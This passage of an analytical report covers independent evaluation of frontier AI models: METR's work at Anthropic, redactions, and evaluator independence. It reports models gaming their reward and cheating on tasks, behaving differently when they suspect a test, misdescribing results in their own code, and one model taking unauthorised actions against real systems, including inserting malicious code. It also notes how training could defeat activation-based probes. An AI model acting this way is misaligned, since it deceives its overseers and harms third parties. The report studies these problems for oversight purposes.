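The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. At the recent doubling times of 105 to 131 days, that equals 16 to 20 months of AI progress. The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead of both.

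METR suspects that its own prompts and task instructions influence how often a model cheats, a problem that deeper access would not fix. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

This is strong evidence that access can't fix a test that no longer works, but seeing the raw reasoning probably still helped METR notice the cheating. If METR had missed it, its software would have scored those runs as successes, and METR might have published a horizon that was much too long. METR doesn't report how many cases it would have missed without the raw reasoning.

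### Tests that the models have outgrown

Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's evaluations have revealed cheating as one reason. Another is that the best models now solve most of the tasks, although The Decoder reported that METR believed in May that its suite could still identify a model much more capable than the best publicly known ones.

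Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 20 new tasks, and each attempt took 160 hours (about a month of work), it would need 9,600 hours of skilled labour, nearly four times what Kwa and colleagues collected for the entire original suite. METR anticipated this problem and, in its October 2025 review, urged Anthropic to develop ways of setting an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

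Much of research is also hard to score automatically. A computer can measure how quickly a model gets a small neural network to a target level of performance, but it can't easily judge whether a research question was worth asking. METR based its September view of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on an automatically scored test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It described the model as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

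### When access is not evidence

By September 2026 leading companies had promised outsiders much deeper access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, addressed how to make sure the results would be useful. Its title fairly summarises the sceptics' view, and other writers shared the same worry that month. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many open questions about the state of the science.

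*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) gives a deeper reason for doubt, which is that the people who measure AI models work under the same competitive pressures and incentives as the people who build them. As developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, the models get better at the evaluation without necessarily becoming safer. White-box tests might have the same problem. Apollo argues that it is harder for training to suppress a signal in a model's activations than to change what the model writes. This seems plausible, but training could still suppress the signal. A developer that repeatedly trained its models until they passed an evaluator's probe could leave the probe unable to detect anything.

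METR's experience suggests some conditions for turning access into evidence. Evaluators should decide how to score cheating before they see the results, or at least publish every version of the estimate, as METR did. To catch a miscount in a company's summary of a survey, they need the raw answers. They also need to measure a problem's effect, not just how often it occurs.

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 show the importance of that last condition. Investigators reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour under test using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal signals. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic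 said almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the test results are suspect but don't know how to correct them.

A small experiment without special access came closer to an answer for a related model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment and one very obvious cue, so peralice calls it tentative.

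Careful reading mattered too, because it showed that Fable 5.2 had been misdescribing the numbers in its own code in some runs that the automatic graders flagged. The model had seemed almost perfectly honest on this broader set of tests, and peralice first suspected that the graders had flagged those runs by mistake.

A customer can add a cue like this but can't remove a suspicion the model already has. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test without saying so in some of the runs that lacked the cue, even 34% is too low. Anthropic has the tools to suppress that suspicion, and peralice had the right comparison. An evaluator with both could estimate how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

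### What would settle the dispute

Separate teams could assess the same version of a model at the same time with different access. One team might only send prompts and read outputs, another could also use activations and fine-tuning, and a third could read company records and interview staff. Each team would record its conclusions, its confidence and the problems it found before seeing the other teams' work. Recording more than the conclusions matters because METR's reviews of Anthropic exposed weak arguments for the overall conclusion without changing it. Each level of access would need several teams, because otherwise a more skilled team could make its level look better than it is.

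In a small experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but METR doubted how much such trials show about real audits. It was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviour that was so broad, common and easy to trigger.

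Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what evaluators find with shallower and deeper access to a frontier model whose faults were unknown in advance. As part of its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR judged one version of Mythos 5.2 twice, the second time with much more internal information. But the two judgments were not independent, because METR knew its first answer when it gave the second.

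The closest case with separate teams followed the UK institute's security incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The worst action was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic and the institute each investigated why the model acted this way, and both published their findings on the same day in October.

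*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute recreated the test in simulation, read the model's reasoning and questioned it about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who had only read the reasoning might have attributed the attack to an honest mistake.

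XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Their conclusions differed on why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or those models may have recognised the test. Rerunning the tests with the newer models' suspicion suppressed would help decide between the two.

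## Who decides what the public may read?

Anthropic and the UK institute each published an explanation of why Mythos 5 attacked real systems, so readers could compare the two. Readers can check much less of METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up that research, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence appeared with them.

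The subject made it hard to decide what to publish. If models help to build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving governments less time to respond. Publishing evidence of how fast this is happening would inform the public, but it could also help a rival learn how to do it.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that they also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work,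 and its forecasts for a future model.

METR worked from the benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the date each one became available to most employees. It did not test the models itself or ask to. With those dates, METR could put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

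Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the part on automated research and published its review on the same day as the assessment.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. By ending an inquiry early, a company can limit what the public learns without redacting a report.

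### "Around twice the rate"

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic maintains, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about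 equally well. The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz points out that including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He adds that these models make it hard to argue, as someone who looked only at public models could, that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace.

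METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

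METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic removed

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below groups the main items by question. The entry on METR's reasons for crediting AI comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), and Mowshowitz reports the conclusion about bottlenecks.

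| Question | What readers can see | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI trend, including unreleased models; METR's overall estimate | Key intermediate measures; estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more ability from the same computation) |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | METR's guess of about 80%; staff opinions and polls | The reasons behind the guess |
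| Could progress speed up further? | The conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it | Details of the bottlenecks; forecasts for future models |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

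Earlier redactions had mattered less than those in the November assessment, which removed most of the argument. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said none of this affected its conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

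METR's reputation makes up for some of this, but less than it would if the hidden evidence were clear. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. METR's own team was not unanimous. It helps to have many people look at ambiguous evidence, because even an honest evaluator can misinterpret it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

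People have already drawn large conclusions from the published figures. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this project and has not seen the unredacted text, used the public estimate to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In outline, her calculation assumes that training computation and better methods each supplied half of the old rate of progress in models' ability. If computation keeps growing as before and overall progress doubles, methods have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times (3²) the labour.

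Cotra's own range was four to nine times, which she then raised to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. But across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same steps give anywhere from about 2.6 to 25 times the labour. The measures that Anthropic removed might narrow that range considerably, but only for people who have seen them.

Forecasters have the same problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Five days after METR published, all of them expected it in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They may be right, but an outsider who disagrees can't examine the evidence that METR found most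 persuasive.

### Just below two, or roughly two?

METR's companion review of the risk report raised the narrower problem that Anthropic had told the public something more definite than it had written in private.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve. The version in force since July 2026 contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it makes, or expects to make, overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI doing research rather than to more computation or other inputs.

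In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors, along with Anthropic's acknowledgement that it was growing less certain about the risks. The private version was less definite about the factor. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

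METR calculated one leading indicator itself, using numbers from the private report, and got 1.97. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, and that such estimates are typically off by about 0.3 in either direction. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but probably not to near zero. "Not yet" was therefore a defensible best guess, but Anthropic stated it as if the matter were settled.

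The wording mattered because the policy uses the same number. A member of the public who compared the August statement with the policy would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached its threshold, while somebody with the private version would have concluded that it might have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers learned this about 12 weeks after the August report. In the same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

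Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published evidence doesn't quite establish that, because METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. For example, if Anthropic had averaged 10 points a year on some index but sustained 12 during its best stretch, progress of 20 points a year would be twice the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest sustained rate. METR warned that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

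It is also unclear how much of the doubling has to come from AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. Both are less than double, but the acceleration might still count under a policy that requires only that it be "plausibly attributable" to AI.

The phrase that Anthropic left out of the public version, which said that the company may have passed a factor of two, reveals no training method and would hardly have helped a competitor. Protecting trade secrets doesn't seem to explain why the versions differ.

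### Parliament asks for the full text

Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November on behalf of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He asked for the complete assessment by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each cut, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White gave the same reason for every redaction, saying the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She called the result a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She also noted that Amodei had called for companies to slow down and for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself.

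Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not stop Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

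Byrne is right about confidentiality. White's explanation is a reason to keep the material from rival developers, not from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could still object that every additional copy might leak, and that an MP's office is less secure than a company laptop. The committee could meet that objection by reading the text on Anthropic's premises and taking no copies. It could also bring a technical adviser, without whom the members might not get much from the text, since the specialists themselves were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

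His complaint about competition is harder to judge. If rivals learned how Anthropic had sped up its research, the whole industry might move faster, which people worried about AI risk would not want. Keeping the methods secret also protects Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would make the same redactions for either reason, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

Mowshowitz would go further than a request. He thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full text of the report, though he accepts heavy redaction if the alternative is no report.

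### The argument for public evidence

In September, before METR had finished its work at Anthropic, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

She argues in part that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, and attempts to do so have proved very difficult. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but these reports seldom contain enough detail to copy the method.

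Publication also brings in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to weigh safety against speed differently. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator delivers only a verdict, outsiders may not be able to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

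She concedes that complete openness is impossible because evaluators have limited time and companies have secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. She was one of the investigators, and she still thinks a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows that information to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The November assessment probably brought METR's understanding much closer to Anthropic's, but it also widened the gap between METR and the public, because METR now knows much more than it can say.

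Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in similar terms. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

The two sides disagree more about evidence of this kind than about safety methods. A company that publishes a better way to monitor its agents makes its rivals safer, while publishing a better way to train them helps rivals develop AI faster. Cotra's point about companies learning from each other is therefore strong for monitoring but weak for algorithmic progress, which METR had to measure to answer its question. Her other two points still apply, because a redaction that keeps a secret from competitors also keeps it from independent scientists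 and from anyone trying to judge METR.

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. Its July 2026 proposal on investigating incidents also covered how investigators should share their findings.

### Between secrecy and full publication

The November assessment relied on a trusted reviewer to read everything and report what it showed. This works well when the reviewer can compare the redacted and unredacted drafts, as METR could for Anthropic's October 2025 sabotage report. It works less well when a company leaves the evidence out from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarized the results. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers did not consider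 whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

A company could strengthen this arrangement by showing the same material to several reviewers who don't confer. If three teams read Anthropic's hidden measures and all arrived at a figure near two, the public would have more reason to believe it than it has now. It would also be useful to know if their answers ranged from 1.3 to 3. Each extra team adds to the risk of a leak, so using several is best kept for questions as important as this one.

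Governments are another possible audience. Officials can act on what they read and, unlike METR, they answer to voters. Some laws already require companies to send the government summaries of their internal risk assessments. But confidential disclosure does little for Cotra's independent scientists, and a government may have its own reasons to keep bad news quiet. A committee could reduce that problem by publishing its opinion of whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, even if it couldn't publish the evidence.

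The easiest compromise is to delay publication. A training method loses its commercial value once rivals have found it or something better, so a company could agree to release redacted passages after a fixed time unless it gave a new reason to withhold them. But the evidence also becomes less useful for decisions over time. If METR's central estimate is right, a six-month delay at Anthropic now covers as much progress as a year's delay used to. Delayed publication would let scientists check whether METR had judged well and decide how far to trust its next assessment, but it would come too late for anyone deciding what to do about the current models.

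Under all of these options, the company still makes the cuts. METR can object to a redaction, but Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A separate referee would not have that worry, and could read the full text, ask the company to justify each cut, and restore any passage whose publication would not help a competitor or an attacker. Byrne also asked for explanations, but he would have had to judge them without seeing the redacted passages.

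A referee would need technical knowledge, no financial interest in any developer, and a deadline of days or weeks. Companies would also have to agree, or be required by law, to follow its decisions. Some rulings would be easy. The referee would withhold descriptions of a training method and allow the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two. Figures for how much each stage of training had sped up would be harder, since a rival might learn from them where to concentrate its effort, but the public might also learn whether METR's 80% was reasonable. The referee might allow a range in place of the exact figures, or set a date for releasing them.

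## Can an evaluator admitted by a company be independent of it?

A referee who ruled on redactions would need to have no financial interest in any AI developer. Evaluators need independence too, but METR's team at Anthropic works at the company's invitation, in its offices and on its computers. In September 2026 the newsletter writer SE Gyges wrote that METR was not a meaningful check on Anthropic.

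An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. It may take the company's money, hold its shares or use its products for free. Its staff may have friends at the company or hope to work there. The company may decide what the evaluator examines and what it can publish, and the evaluator may have no power to stop a release it has concerns about.

### The case against METR

Gyges points to METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that it would also matter if the accountant's managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw.

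The second complaint is about money. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but Gyges reports that its recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

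METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges thinks only a few of them evaluate models, and doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing. That somewhat understates METR's capacity, since its website lists 25 technical staff and it soon sent six people to Anthropic. But six people can't closely watch a company of that size, so they depend on its employees to tell them where to look.

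The last objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them, and Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The terms Anthropic announced a month later made METR's right to publish contractually enforceable but gave it no power to stop anything. This is arguably the most serious objection, because METR could hire more people and keep those with close ties off a project, but it can't give itself authority over Anthropic. Gyges considers it the least serious.

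Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and that critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has left to work at METR.

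These ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friends at a company might make it lenient, while a long-held belief that AI threatens humanity might make it too quick to find danger. METR's published work doesn't clearly show either bias. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it accepted that the risk was low but criticised the arguments for that conclusion.

### Where METR's money comes from

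METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR's work. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. The commitments of around $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and research on AI that improves itself, among other projects.

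METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This second rule matters because those employees can be important donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the lab received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI from the inside, and Anthropic is OpenAI's closest competitor. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but it would have to replace a large part of its income if those donors stopped giving.

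METR's rule doesn't cover money that passes through a foundation, which is the kind Gyges complains about. If the $10 million from RAND is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. METR could probably survive losing that much, so the donor's leverage would be limited. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents the problem as structural, because billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for new evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures". Some of the donors may want evaluators to find danger even if it costs them money, but an outsider can't tell whether that motive is stronger than the wish to protect their investments.

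METR also depends on companies for free tokens, though it could afford to buy the tokens for its most important tests of released models. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a time-horizon test that used 32 billion tokens would cost $320,000, or less than 0.5% of $71 million. METR's total bill would be higher because it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. But companies don't sell access to their unreleased models, so METR would still depend on them for that access even if it refused every free token.

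### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It asks staff whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the full details of a conflict were published. This test is demanding if METR applies it honestly, but METR is judging its own conflicts. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review them publicly. This would cost little compared with METR's budget, and METR could show the firm personal details that it wouldn't want to publish.

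Curi reports that METR answered the complaint about Christiano by saying he joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. That rules out a conflict from the board seat during the investigation, but not one from earlier ties. AI companies and safety officials also point out that the research community is small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to evaluate their models. Excluding anyone with a friend or former colleague at a company would rule out many of the most capable evaluators. A narrower rule could still bar close relatives of its staff, recent employees and job candidates from evaluating that company.

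Future employment is the least regulated of these ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR publicly disclosed this, but the team was small, so one person could have had considerable influence. An evaluator who hopes for a job offer has a reason to avoid a harsh conclusion, even if nobody at the company brings up the job, and may not notice the effect.

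### Who chooses the questions?

A company can influence an honest evaluator without requiring it to change a conclusion, because the company can decide what the evaluator investigates. For example, OpenAI set the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic ended METR's check on how Anthropic divided its computing power.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. If a developer claims that it monitors all its internal agents, for example, the evaluator looks for unmonitored ones. This makes a narrow investigation easier to spot, because readers can see which claims nobody tested. But the developer writes the claims, so it can avoid a subject by saying nothing about it. Evaluators would also need the right to raise questions that no claim covers.

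*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said its priority was to develop methods that others could use. Gyges and METR therefore agreed that METR had not been an auditor. Gyges criticizes Amodei for comparing teams like METR to bank supervisors, and METR for not correcting him.

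### Auditors and bank supervisors

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the usual arrangements for a listed company and a national bank in the United States.

| | Financial auditor | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | A committee of the company's board | The government | Anthropic, by agreement |
| Who pays? | The company | Banks, through compulsory fees | Donors, with free tokens from companies |
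| What can it demand? | Whatever it needs to judge the accounts | The bank's records | What the contract allows |
| What can it do if it objects? | Refuse to approve the accounts | Order changes, impose fines, remove managers | Publish its objection |
| Who can dismiss it? | The company, which must report any disagreement | Nobody at the bank | Anthropic |

METR is more independent than a financial auditor in one respect, because the company it examines doesn't pay it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also set up a public board to inspect auditors and required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years.

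An auditor has more power than METR, though. A listed company generally can't meet its legal duties with accounts that its auditor has refused to approve, whereas Anthropic can release a model that METR has criticised. Auditors also have detailed rules for what accounts should show, so a second auditor can redo the work and spot a lenient decision. There are no comparable rules for assessing whether a model would undermine human control, so an AI evaluator has to rely more on judgment, which makes favouritism harder to detect.

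Bank supervision suggests that an evaluator's independence depends less on who pays it than on whether the payer can stop. The main supervisor of national banks gets nearly all its income from fees it charges them, but a bank can't withhold its fee or send the examiners away after a harsh report. Federal law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. Bank regulators have far greater powers than METR, though Gyges overstates them by writing that regulators send people to prison, which only courts can do.

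METR can tell the public more than a bank supervisor can, because supervisors keep their examination reports confidential and banks are not allowed to publish them. Confidentiality does supervisors little harm, since they can act on evidence that nobody else has seen, but METR can only persuade people, and each redaction makes it less able to do so.

### Standards written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, is trying to set common standards for this work. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on companies not to own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls on each company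 to admit several organisations, protect them from retaliation, and let them speak directly to its board.

Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, but Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture. Unlike METR's right to publish, access to the board would let an evaluator take an urgent problem directly to people with authority over the managers, without waiting for a public report to be redacted.

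In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a more detailed standard with a checklist, which METR used for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman found that the standard's checklist covers team members' current work for the developer or a direct competitor, but leaves out job talks, recent employment and past consulting. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left the company, but the report's checklist doesn't mention that earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

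AEF-1 also forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid control by the developer's competitors. Goodfire, an interpretability company, took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also argues that the standard can't remove an evaluator's worry about whether it will be invited back, and that it doesn't require evaluators' donors to reveal their own stakes in AI companies.

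Most of these gaps are easy to fix. The Forum could set how far back past employment counts, ask about job offers, and apply the same rules to ties with competitors as to ties with the developer. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts may already cover some of these gaps, but evaluators are less likely to overlook a specific question. A harder problem to fix is that evaluators wrote the rules for judging evaluators. American accountants also set their own auditing standards for listed companies until Congress gave that job to the new public board.

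AVERI, the nonprofit that supplied questions for Google's enclave pilot, works on what an audit should involve. Former OpenAI employees founded it, so it has the same kind of personal ties as METR. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes eight principles from AVERI's Miles Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions. The principles include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. One aim is to make audits comparable, since developers currently view and measure risks differently.

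AVERI also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if somebody tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how much confidence a result deserves, unlike the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can examine. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not have reached the highest level, because it relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. A clear label would prevent a company from presenting a brief check as a full audit. But a thorough auditor can still have a conflict of interest, so readers would also need to know who chose and paid the auditor.

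### Accenture and other paid evaluators

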